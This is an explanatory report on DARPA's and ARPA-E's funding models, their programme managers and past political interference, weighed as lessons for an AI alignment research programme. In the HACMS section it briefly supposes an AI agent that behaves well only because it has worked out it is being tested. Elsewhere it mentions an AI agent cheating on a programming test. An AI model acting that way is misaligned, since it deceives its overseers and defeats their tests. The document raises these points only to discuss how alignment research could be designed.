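Long before she ran ARIA, Kathleen Fisher started and managed two DARPA programmes, according to the biography for her talk *From Quadcopters to Helicopters*. One was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tried to build vehicle software that hackers could not break into.

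### From pitch to programme

Applicants come with a programme already in mind. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, they send a résumé and a preliminary proposal, and those who succeed are appointed for two years, with a possible extension to four. Older descriptions of the job usually give three to five years. Applicants make a practice pitch at the interview, but the plan can change a lot afterwards. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, a former manager recalls arriving with a fairly clear idea and then doing "a ton of things" outside it.

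The proposal has to answer a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The Computing Community Consortium (2021), an American group that speaks for computing researchers, lists eight of them. The answers in this table come mostly from *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, so they may differ from Fisher's original pitch. The cost comes from Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability*, and may differ too.

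| Heilmeier's question | An answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build vehicle software that attackers can't take over remotely |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | They test software after writing it, which misses rare errors |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Mathematical proof that the code is correct; computers and proof tools have improved, and two working examples exist |
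| Who cares? | The armed forces, and later makers of cars and medical devices |
| What are the risks? | Proofs may take too much labour, or the software may run too slowly |
| What will it cost? | About $60 million |
| How long will it take? | Three phases of 18 months |
| What are the exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles after each phase |

The two working examples were seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a machine). Researchers in Australia and France had already proved them correct, and Fisher and her co-authors call these examples crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. This earlier research included some of the slowest work: proving seL4 correct took about 11 person-years, for only 10,000 lines of code. An alignment programme with nothing similar to build on would be riskier, and a manager could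 easily spend her whole term creating the basic tools.

To start a programme, a manager has to convince only her office director and the director of DARPA, according to *Cloning DARPA Successfully* in Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA then publishes a call for proposals. Government reviewers read the bids, but the manager has a large say in which teams win and doesn't have to follow an outside panel's ranking. Once work begins, she tracks the teams' progress against technical milestones and can stop funding projects that miss them.

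US law makes this easier by letting DARPA appoint scientists and engineers for fixed terms without the usual civil-service competition. It also lets DARPA sign "other transactions", agreements exempt from most federal procurement rules, which helps when a start-up or university has never worked for the Pentagon. DARPA also offers prizes of up to $10 million and funds small "seedlings" to find out whether an unlikely idea is worth a full programme. These tools help projects start faster, but they don't protect anyone's job or budget.

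Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The agency has six technical offices and no laboratories of its own. DARPA (2020) reported about 100 programme managers and overheads of about 5%, and a 2016 copy of DARPA's *Our Research* gave a total of roughly 250 programmes. If those older figures still hold, a typical manager now oversees about $40 million a year across two or three programmes.

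### Trying to hack a helicopter

HACMS began by testing how secure its vehicles were. DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

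The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. For the aircraft pair, they tried out new tools on the quadcopter, whose design was open to everyone on the programme. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

In the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in programming languages that rule out common kinds of error. They then proved several things about the whole system, including that it would discard any message that was badly formed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motors. The hackers had another six weeks to break in and failed.

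Engineers can rarely replace all the software in a real vehicle, so in the second phase the researchers left some unproven code in place. They put an ordinary camera application in one compartment of the onboard computer and the critical software in another, with seL4 keeping the two apart. They gave the hackers full control of the camera's compartment. The hackers wrecked the camera software but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter's flight tests came 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

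DARPA's *HACMS* adds that the hackers attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again. According to DARPA, nobody has hacked the system since. That is impressive if true, but *HACMS* is a promotional account of DARPA's own programme.

The proofs also depend on assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. The proofs did not stop an attacker from jamming the radio signal. Even CompCert had bugs, in a part that nobody had yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think it unlikely that anyone will ever prove all software fully correct.

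The programme suited DARPA unusually well because its tests had a clear result, which was whether the hackers got in. It would be harder to design such a test for an alignment programme. An AI agent that behaves well for six weeks might have the right aims, or it might have worked out that someone is testing it.

### What managers do with their freedom

The best evidence comes from the chip industry. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010) studtied four chip technologies that a single DARPA office supported between 1992 and 2008. Fuchs interviewed about fifty people, including DARPA managers, company researchers and professors. She concluded that managers influence technology largely by building networks, since they know what separate groups are doing and can bring them together.

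One manager told her how he had begun to fund work on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) showed him a graph with two data points. The manager said two points weren't enough for a programme and asked for a third. It arrived the next day, and he sent some money. He also rang a scientist at IBM, learned IBM was looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million. DARPA then required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. The manager believed DARPA's backing had also persuaded IBM to spend its own money.

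This manager went looking for people and found a common theme in their work, whereas a peer-review panel can choose only among the proposals it receives. A programme manager for AI alignment could do the same, for example by connecting university theorists with company researchers who have access to the most advanced models.

But Fuchs studied one office and one industry. Of the four technologies, two had already gone into mainstream chips and experts thought the other two might prove critical. Her study can therefore show how managers helped promising technologies advance, but not how often managers with the same freedom backed the wrong people, or what IBM would have done without DARPA.

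The argument for trusting a manager also rests on the weaknesses of panels. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), a review of the evidence, finds that many funders put novel research at a disadvantage. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores, a modest penalty given that about 21% of all proposals succeeded.

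Removing the review panel may not be enough to make officials take risks. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation ran a scheme for risky research in which its own staff chose projects without outside review. The scheme did very well at producing transformative science, yet staff routinely used only a small part of the money available. DARPA's managers have more reason to take risks, because they arrive with a programme to build and have only a few years to do it.

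Franzoni and Veugelers also doubt that DARPA's methods would work everywhere. Paying for several rival approaches at once suits research with a defined mission. Releasing money in stages suits projects that can start small, run quick tests or meet clear milestones, which they think most natural science projects can't do.

Only some alignment research produces results quickly enough for regular progress reviews. An experiment on why an AI agent cheats in a programming test might take a few weeks and give a clear result. Work on a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals might produce no results in 18 months, even if it was going well. A manager who has to show progress at every review will be tempted to fund the experiment and drop the theory.

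### What the director can take back

Managers owe much of their freedom to Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961 and, according to Fuchs, began the tradition of relying on office directors and managers to run research programmes. Heilmeier controlled programmes much more tightly in the 1970s and insisted on concrete deliverables and milestones. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tied funding to targets that teams typically had to meet within six to nine months. Under him, many calls for proposals also barred universities and small start-ups from leading bids, so they had to team up with large established suppliers.

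The managers Fuchs studied kept their skills and many of their working habits under Tether. They still brought people together and vouched for new technologies, but they spent less of their effort on star academics and more on getting established companies to work with universities and start-ups. Tether had changed which research they could easily support. An alignment manager could be in the same position if a new director wanted results that industry could use within a year.

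The director also has superiors, since DARPA reports through the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The Trump administration appointed the current director, Stephen Winchell, in May 2025, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. DARPA depends on Congress for its money and says it could not fulfil its mission without consistent congressional support. Nothing in DARPA's way of working gives its director the protection from dismissal that ARIA's chief executive has.

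Managers' short terms are also a problem for long-term research. HACMS's three 18-month phases added up to four and a half years, longer than a manager can now normally serve. Fisher was back at Tufts University by August 2015, when she gave the talk *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs* (2015). HACMS was still running the following May, according to Avionics Magazine's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), so it survived her departure.

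Starting a second programme on the same subject is harder than finishing the first. DARPA reminds recruits that every day is "one less day to make your mark", and a new manager will usually make a bigger impression with her own idea than with her predecessor's.

Formal methods kept their supporters. Congress told the Pentagon to study tools like those from HACMS, as Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale*, and DARPA still promotes them in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. But HACMS had produced a helicopter that hackers couldn't take over, a success that is easy to explain to a general or a senator. If an alignment programme ended with only partial answers, someone inside the agency would have to argue for continuing the work, and the manager who understood it best would probably have left.

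## How often has DARPA been redirected from above?

Outsiders have clearly intervened in DARPA's work at least three times. In 1969 Congress restricted the research the military could fund, in 1990 the Pentagon removed DARPA's director, and in 2003 Congress closed one of the agency's offices. Two other large changes, in the mid-1970s and after 2001, came mostly through DARPA's own directors. The agency survived each time, but lost something different.

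| When | Who acted, and how | What DARPA lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Congress required a military purpose for research | Part of its agenda |
| 1975–77 | DARPA's director moved AI money to military tasks | Part of its agenda |
| 1990 | The Pentagon removed the director | Its leader |
| 2003 | Congress banned spending on one programme | That programme, its office and its money |
| 2001–04 | DARPA's managers moved money away from universities | Part of its agenda |
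| 2025–26 | The Pentagon chose a new director and cut its list of priorities | Nothing obvious so far |

### From open-ended AI research to military tasks

DARPA, then called ARPA, gave AI researchers a lot of freedom in the 1960s. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, says the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider set up the agency's computing office in 1962. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, was busy with missile defence and mostly left him alone. For the rest of the decade, each head of the office could choose his own successor. ARPA also funded an MIT project on shared computers, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider had justified the project to the military as research on command and control, although he really wanted to change how people used computers.

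The first pressure on ARPA's AI research came from inside the agency. Lawrence Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, so ARPA had to justify AI spending to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress.

In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the defence authorisation act for 1970. It barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a specific military function. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried about the military's hold over university science. So the politicians who pushed ARPA towards shorter-term research were partly trying to get the military out of universities, rather than to increase weapons research.

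The amendment did not last long. Some programme managers thought they could satisfy it by rewriting their project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. But the council also concludes that the amendment, and the mood behind it, made government research more short-term. The Pentagon handed several of its basic computing programmes to the National Science Foundation. ARPA's computing office had originally classed all its research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half its budget was for "exploratory development", which is closer to practical use.

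Funding for the main AI centres, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not fall much, but researchers had to write more interim reports and produce more tangible results.

A speech recognition programme shows how this could affect long-term research. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. His advisers set the goal of building a system that could understand 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out in advance how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's managers believed the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

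The research survived because companies wanted it. IBM continued to work on speech, and two former Carnegie Mellon students spent several years there before founding Dragon Systems, which released a successful dictation program in 1997. DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. An alignment programme might not survive in the same way. AI companies would probably continue the parts that improve their products, but they have less reason to pay for a theory that might take twenty years to develop or might show that they shouldn't release something.

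George Heilmeier, who had worked in industry and then as a senior research official at the Pentagon, became DARPA's director in 1975 and pushed its AI research further toward applications. The Pentagon had set up a panel to assess this research after the Lighthill Report criticised the field in Britain, and the panel raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. One programme manager remembered "tremendous pressure" to produce things that looked useful in the short term. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office in 1974, found that it had changed, and DARPA struggled to find a successor for him.

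It is hard to say how much of this Congress caused. The war was squeezing research budgets anyway, and Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. The National Research Council also sees the change as partly a natural result of success, because a decade of basic research had produced ideas ready for large trials, such as ARPANET. Without the amendment, DARPA would probably still have put more money into applications, though perhaps more slowly.

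The change was also partly reversible. Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols at DARPA, became head of its computing office in 1979 and set out to rebuild the office's basic research. In 1978 he had started a programme on designing more complex computer chips. He let university researchers propose much of its content and publish freely, and he accepted projects with only an indirect connection to defence. The programme's budget grew from less than $15 million in 1979 to over $93 million in 1982. Sun Microsystems was among the companies that grew out of the research.

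AI research regained less of its old freedom. Between 1984 and 1988, DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from $21.6 million to $36 million, while spending on applied AI rose from $56 million to $151 million, largely because of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Basic research's share of the combined total therefore fell from 28% to 19%.

### The director who invested in a chip company

In May 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Craig Fields to run DARPA, according to AP's *Cheney Names Head of Pentagon Research Agency* (1989). Fields had joined the agency 15 years earlier as a programme manager. On 20 April 1990, the Pentagon disclosed that it had reassigned him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's High-Tech Promoter Transferred* (1990).

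Physics Today's *DREAMS OF FIELDS TAKE HIM TO MCC* reports that officials had told Fields to resign, accept another job or be fired. His decision to invest $4 million in Gazelle Microcircuits, a small Californian chip company, had apparently provoked them. The investment was less than 0.4% of DARPA's $1.1 billion annual budget.

The investment was legal because Congress had recently authorised an experimental scheme that let DARPA put money directly into companies, as The Scientist's *Darpa Buys Into Tiny Computer Chips Firm* explains. DARPA could share in the proceeds if Gazelle sold stock, or collect royalties on its chips. But the press reported that the money had saved Gazelle from a Japanese buyer, which made the deal look like industrial policy. The Bush administration disliked industrial policy, and Fields had already clashed with senior officials by calling for government support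 for high-definition television. The Christian Science Monitor opinion piece *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit* maintains that the White House wanted DARPA to fund only military technology. These earlier disputes probably contributed to Fields's removal, with the Gazelle deal as the final trigger.

Congress had given DARPA the power to invest in companies, but Fields was still dismissed after using it. Members of Congress and electronics executives were furious, but he did not get his job back. In July he joined MCC, a private research consortium. The Los Angeles Times' *MCC High-Tech Consortium Taps Fields* (1990) called his dismissal a symbol of the administration's antipathy to industrial policy.

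In this case politicians were pushing an agency away from industrial goals, whereas an alignment researcher would fear a push toward them. The same method would work just as well in that direction. A Pentagon that wanted cheaper computing could remove a director who insisted on funding alignment.

DARPA's name has changed with the debate about its purpose. ARPA became DARPA in 1972. Histories usually date the change back to ARPA to 1993, when the Clinton administration wanted the agency's research to help civilian industry too, and the return to DARPA to 1996.

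### Congress closes an office

After the attacks of September 2001, DARPA began Total Information Awareness (TIA), a group of projects to find signs of terrorist plots in very large collections of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts their budget at $137.5 million for fiscal year 2003 and the request for fiscal year 2004 at $169.2 million. John Poindexter, who had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, ran the office responsible, and his past hurt TIA's reputation.

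Congress began early in 2003 by requiring the Defense Secretary, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA to submit a detailed report on TIA by 20 May. The programme also got a milder name, Terrorism Information Awareness. Neither step calmed its critics. Then a plan emerged for a website where people could bet on terrorist attacks, and Senator Ron Wyden said this gave him another reason to kill TIA. Poindexter resigned in August.

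In late September 2003 Congress banned spending on the Terrorism Information Awareness programme and ordered DARPA to immediately close the office that ran it. The House approved the defence spending bill containing these measures by 407 votes to 15, according to Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program*.

But some of the work continued. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) contains an exception for tools used in foreign counterterrorism intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. Global Issues is therefore wrong to claim that Congress banned the technology from every other programme. Secrecy News' *TIA TERMINATED, BUT NIMD LIVES ON* (2003) also noted that other parts of the government would continue similar data-mining research.

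DARPA lost one office and a controversial subject but was otherwise fine, and the Pentagon's science and technology budget rose that year (Computing Research Association, 2003). Intelligence agencies could still use some of the results. The precedent suggests that public control of research is not simply a threat to it, since Congress acted openly and by a huge majority on behalf of people who did not want the government to search their data. Yet the public could no longer see the research that survived. If Congress closed an alignment programme, the programme's methods for monitoring AI agents might also continue to be used out of public view.

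### What happened to university computer science?

DARPA's total spending on computer science research rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004. Over the same period, the amount that went to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total. DARPA first acknowledged the shift in the spring of 2005, when staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked about it, according to *DARPA COMES DOWN TO EARTH* (2005).

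A U.S. House committee held a hearing on the subject that year. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, suggested that the agency might now be funding work that combined several disciplines, so less of it counted as computer science. The Computing Research Association's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) challenged this explanation, pointing out that an appendix to Tether's own testimony gave five different reasons.

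DARPA's comptroller had compiled the list. DARPA had moved from researching high-performance computing to building supercomputers, and it was funding much less unclassified work on information security. It thought research on intelligent software was ready for use in larger systems. Its classified computing programmes had grown, and universities received none of that money. The end of TIA had cost universities $11–12 million a year.

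Only the last of these was clearly an order from outside, and it explains about an eighth of the $91 million fall. The others look more like DARPA's own decisions, although the growth in secret work presumably reflected what the Pentagon wanted after 2001. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2005) put more of the blame on politicians. It claimed that Homeland Security officials had pushed DARPA to restrict its funding, and that grants once open to universities could now go only to military contractors. The second claim can't be literally true, since universities were still getting $123 million.

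The fall may also be smaller than it looks. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* points out that DARPA's figures leave out classified work and projects on which a university was a subcontractor. Because Tether limited who could lead bids, some researchers may have kept their DARPA money through a defence company. Even so, they would have had less say over what to study. Researchers complained that DARPA now preferred projects with quick military results.

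DARPA lost its earlier research agenda while almost everything else stayed the same. It had more money for computing than before, and Tether kept his job from June 2001 until February 2009, through the hearing and the complaints. An alignment programme could lose its agenda in the same way if DARPA kept the budget but moved the money from university theorists to contractors building safer drones, and the published total would not show the change.

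### DARPA under Trump's second administration

The Trump administration made Stephen Winchell DARPA's director in 2025, and he was still director in July 2026. Before his appointment, he was chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's "algorithmic warfare" team, and then ran an AI and autonomy portfolio for another Pentagon office, according to DARPA's *Stephen Winchell*.

His superior is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In November 2025, Michael cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six to deliver applied technology faster (McKenzie 2025). The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics in contested areas, quantum and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons, and hypersonic weapons. Michael told senators that the old list was a "laundry list" that diluted resources, though the Pentagon says other important areas will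 still get money.

Michael has also claimed that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership", according to ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael's 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026). Taken literally, this covers DARPA, but there is no public sign that he has used the list to stop a DARPA programme. DARPA has renamed and reshaped two of its technology offices to suit "modern national security demands", in the words of DefenseScoop's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, but it's unclear whether the idea came from Winchell or from someone above him.

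DARPA's funding looks safe for now. The president has requested 17% more for 2027 than Congress approved for 2026, although Congress may not agree. Winchell still talks like a traditional DARPA director. Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* reports that at a 2026 conference he invited people to bring him ideas too wild for anyone else.

The Pentagon has disrupted the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military buy commercial technology, much more than DARPA. Defense Secretary Hegseth placed it under Michael's leadership, as Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in May. In July its new director, Owen West, was cutting its technology priorities from seven to three, according to *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026). By October West had taken a "leave of absence" to help with a new push on autonomous warfare, and Travis Metz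 had replaced him. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026) cites a source who said that both men would report directly to Hegseth. Counting Michael, who was acting director in November 2025, DIU had three heads in less than a year.

DIU's job is to get products to soldiers soon, so ministers and generals have more reason to interfere with it than with DARPA. But the same officials have power over both, and could interfere with DARPA too.

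### Why has DARPA lasted?

One explanation is that DARPA lasts because it does what the Defense Department wants. This fits the 1970s, when Congress and the Pentagon asked for military relevance and DARPA supplied it, and 1990, when Fields lost his job after pursuing a goal the administration rejected. If this is right, DARPA is a poor model for protecting alignment research, because it survives by giving up the research its department doesn't value.

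TIA doesn't fit so well. DARPA was working on counterterrorism, the administration's main concern, and President Bush supported the programme, but Congress ended it anyway. DARPA has to satisfy both the Pentagon and Congress, and pleasing one can annoy the other.

Another explanation is that a director whom the Pentagon trusts can protect long-term research. The National Research Council describes ARPA as "extremely sensitive to the personality and vision of its director", and it credits Ruina with putting scientific merit above immediate military use. The recovery of basic computing research in the late 1970s fits this explanation too. Robert Fossum, DARPA's director at the time, recalls in the Department of Defense's *DARPA Director Robert Fossum* that he had been friends with William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, since college. But the National Research Council gives Kahn most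 of the credit for the recovery, and the friendship may have had little to do with it.

Relying on a trusted director is risky because he may not want to protect long-term research. Tether kept the Pentagon's confidence for nearly eight years, and many computer scientists thought he used it to make their research more short-term. Heilmeier did something similar in AI. The Pentagon removed Fields, who wanted to use DARPA's freedom more boldly.

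The long-term projects that did best had a manager who could honestly describe them as useful to the military while letting researchers pursue something broader. Licklider did this with command and control, and Kahn did it with chips. A manager could make a similar case for alignment, since generals presumably want AI systems that follow orders. The case would be harder to make for research into whether some systems are too dangerous to build, or into AI that only civilians will use.

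Licklider also benefited from being easy to overlook. In 1965 his office was still spending only about $15 million a year, and his director was focused on missiles. An alignment programme at DARPA would lack that advantage, because applied AI is now one of the Pentagon's six priorities, with a senior official answerable for its progress.

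## How did ARPA-E survive presidents who proposed to abolish it?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds high-risk energy research within the US Department of Energy. Congress created it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009, according to ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a think-tank report. Donald Trump proposed closing the agency in every budget of his first term, and each time Congress increased its funding. In his second term he has asked for deep cuts instead of closure, and Congress has partly agreed.

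ARPA-E's program directors have much the same job as DARPA's program managers. Outside scientists score the applications, but the agency doesn't have to follow the scores.

### What the presidents requested and what Congress paid

This table shows ARPA-E's budget in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. A dash marks a year when the president did not propose a large cut.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted by Congress |
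|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 306 |
| 2018 | Closure | 353 |
| 2019 | Closure | 366 |
| 2020 | Closure | 425 |
| 2021 | Closure | 427 |
| 2022 | – | 450 |
| 2023 | – | 470 |
| 2024 | – | 460 |
| 2025 | 450 | 460 |
| 2026 | 200 | 350 |
| 2027 | 200 | 300 (House committee's proposal) |

ARPA-E's budget grew by 40% over the four years when Trump tried to close it, and by 8% over the next four. The enacted budget figures from 2019 onwards come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026).

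A president's budget is only a request. Congress writes the spending laws, and the president must sign or veto each one as a whole. The law that funded ARPA-E for 2026 also funded nuclear weapons, dams and several other departments. ARPA-E received less than 1% of the law's energy and water spending, so a president who vetoed the law to get rid of the agency would also have held up money for everything else in it.

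The agency also had support in both parties. Congress rejected the first proposal to close it while Republicans controlled both houses. In 2026 a House committee with a Republican majority proposed $300 million for the following year, 50% more than Trump had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

In 2026, however, Congress cut ARPA-E's budget by $110 million, or 24%, though it refused to reduce it to $200 million. The House committee's figure for 2027 would cut another $50 million. If Congress keeps compromising with the president, starting from a lower figure each year, ARPA-E could shrink a great deal without anyone voting to close it. Congress may find it easier to resist a proposal to abolish an agency than a proposal to halve it, because abolition leaves less room for compromise.

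Long-term plans have not protected the budget either. In its 2025 budget request, the Department of Energy projected that ARPA-E would get $460 million in 2026 and $493 million by 2029. Congress had authorised up to $761 million for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §16538*. But an authorisation only limits what Congress may later provide, and Congress provided $460 million for 2025.

### The $91 million that ARPA-E could not spend

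Even after Congress has voted the money, officials might refuse to spend it, which is called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president must first send Congress a message explaining what he wants to withhold and why. He may delay spending only for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, and not because he dislikes a programme. He may propose cancelling money for any reason, but he must release it unless Congress passes a law approving the cancellation within 45 legislative days.

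In May 2017 Trump's first budget asked Congress to cancel about $46 million that ARPA-E had not yet committed, and to let the agency spend another $45 million on shutting down by mid-2019. The Energy Department then told ARPA-E to withhold all $91 million, as if Congress had already approved the request, even though Trump had not sent Congress a special message.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, heard about the withheld money in September. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had been pressing for an answer, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017). ARPA-E officials confirmed to GAO that the department had ordered them to withhold the money. The department's lawyers later admitted to "limited oral conversations" about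 this and said the money was available again. In December, GAO concluded in *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation* (2017) that the withholding was illegal.

The protection worked, but it depended on officials telling the auditors the truth. GAO treats a delay caused by poor administration as impoundment only if there is concrete evidence that someone meant to withhold the money. If ARPA-E's staff had blamed slow paperwork, GAO would have had a much weaker case.

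It also helped that most of ARPA-E's money has no expiry date, so the agency could still use the $91 million once the department released it. But this also lets an agency build up large reserves, which are a tempting target for cuts. OpenOMB's *Advanced Research Projects Agency--Energy*, a copy of an official spending schedule, shows that the agency started one year with $553 million uncommitted, more than the $420 million of new money on the same schedule.

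### The delays that were legal

Funding delays hurt the research teams more than the proposal to abolish ARPA-E did. According to ARPA-E officials, the Energy Department's deputy chief of staff told them orally on 6 April 2017 to stop negotiating all new awards. The department's management office said it knew of no such order. A month later, the department began a formal review of whether its new funding matched the administration's priorities. It approved ARPA-E's funding in stages until September.

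Nearly all of it got through, but the review affected 68 awards. Many of the teams had already won a competition and were negotiating their contracts. GAO interviewed ten of them for *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018). They most often complained of project delays and trouble staffing their teams. Ten interviews can't show how common these problems were, but a university group could plausibly lose a good researcher while waiting five months to learn whether she would be paid.

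GAO decided that the president did not have to report this delay to Congress. The Impoundment Control Act therefore protected the $91 million, which had not been assigned to any project, but did not help scientists who had already been told they had won funding.

The department promised to reduce the uncertainty by reviewing future funding calls before publishing them. This is better for applicants, but it could make political interference harder to see. If officials block a call for alignment research before publication, there will be no winning team to complain, and outsiders may never learn that anyone had planned the programme.

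### Has the protection held since 2025?

Congress still sets ARPA-E's budget, and the agency was still making grants in August 2026, including for energy storage and fusion, according to Grist. But the Energy Department has become a much less reliable partner for researchers.

The Department of Energy cancelled $12.5 billion of projects across its programmes, most of them in October 2025, as Marshall reports in *Report documents $12B in DOE project cancellations* (2026). Many of those projects are still unresolved. Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* describes a study by former officials, which found that the department had formally withdrawn the money from only 30 projects. Thousands of others had waited more than a year for the department to settle disputes, complete awards or respond to milestones that would release the next payment.

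New awards also slowed in 2025. The department announced only as many that year as in the first three months of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*. In April the department lifted a pause on nearly 2,000 awards, but new spending activity then fell sharply. The federation suspects a staff shortage was the cause.

These figures cover the whole department, so they don't measure how badly ARPA-E itself fared, but they show how a government can hold up research without openly refusing to spend. If a department has lost the people who process grants, it is very hard to prove that a late payment is deliberate. A small alignment group with a few months of savings could run out of money whether or not the delay was intended.

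### From clean energy to "energy dominance"

ARPA-E's purpose is now described quite differently, although its law has not changed much. Its goals under that law are to reduce energy imports and emissions, improve efficiency and keep America ahead in energy technology. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) emphasized restoring "U.S. energy dominance". The 2027 request went further and refocused the agency on AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, according to ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*.

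Some of this change would probably have happened anyway. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have become far cheaper since ARPA-E began, and a 2026 evaluation by the National Academies also advised the agency to move on to harder problems such as fusion, seasonal energy storage and carbon-free steel. The administration and the National Academies both support work on fusion, though for somewhat different reasons, so not every new fusion grant should be counted as political redirection.

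Still, a law with several goals lets each government stress the ones it likes. If Congress told an agency to make AI both safe and competitive, a president could neglect safety without asking Congress to change the law.

Politics can also hurt a technology after ARPA-E has funded it. Natron Energy received an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries and announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina in 2024. Grist reports that Trump's re-election reduced investors' interest in electric vehicles, and that the company could not raise the money and closed in 2025.

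### What could ARPA-E's defenders point to?

ARPA-E's supporters could cite encouraging figures in budget fights. According to ITIF, by February 2017, 580 project teams had received about $1.5 billion from ARPA-E, formed 56 companies and raised more than $1.8 billion from private investors. These figures don't show how many of the companies would have existed without ARPA-E.

Congress had also ordered an independent assessment. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) covered the agency's first six years, using agency records, case studies and interviews. About half of the projects had published peer-reviewed research, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. The committee found that ARPA-E was not failing and did not need reform, and warned that pressure for quick successes could do real harm.

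This was a cautious verdict. The committee had only about three years of completed projects to judge, and energy technologies usually take decades to reach the market. It also did not try to compare ARPA-E's benefits with its costs, or with the benefits of spending the money in other ways.

Three years later, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) provided the most careful test. It compared 25 startups that the agency had funded in 2010 with other young clean-technology companies, in a set of 1,287. After adjusting for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment, it found that the ARPA-E startups later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms. Promising applicants that ARPA-E had rejected did no better than other companies, so the advantage didn't arise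 simply because innovative firms were more likely to apply. But ARPA-E's staff may have been good at spotting companies that would have filed more patents anyway.

The business results were less impressive. The funded startups did better than the rejected applicants, but no better than similar clean-technology firms at raising venture capital, surviving or finding a buyer. With only 25 funded companies, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Goldstein gave a more favourable interpretation in a University of Cambridge press release, suggesting that ARPA-E may help companies with riskier ideas do as well as companies with safer ones.

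The White House had argued that private investors were better placed to finance this kind of research. ARPA-E's supporters could cite this study's findings on patents in response, while its critics could cite the lack of a commercial advantage.

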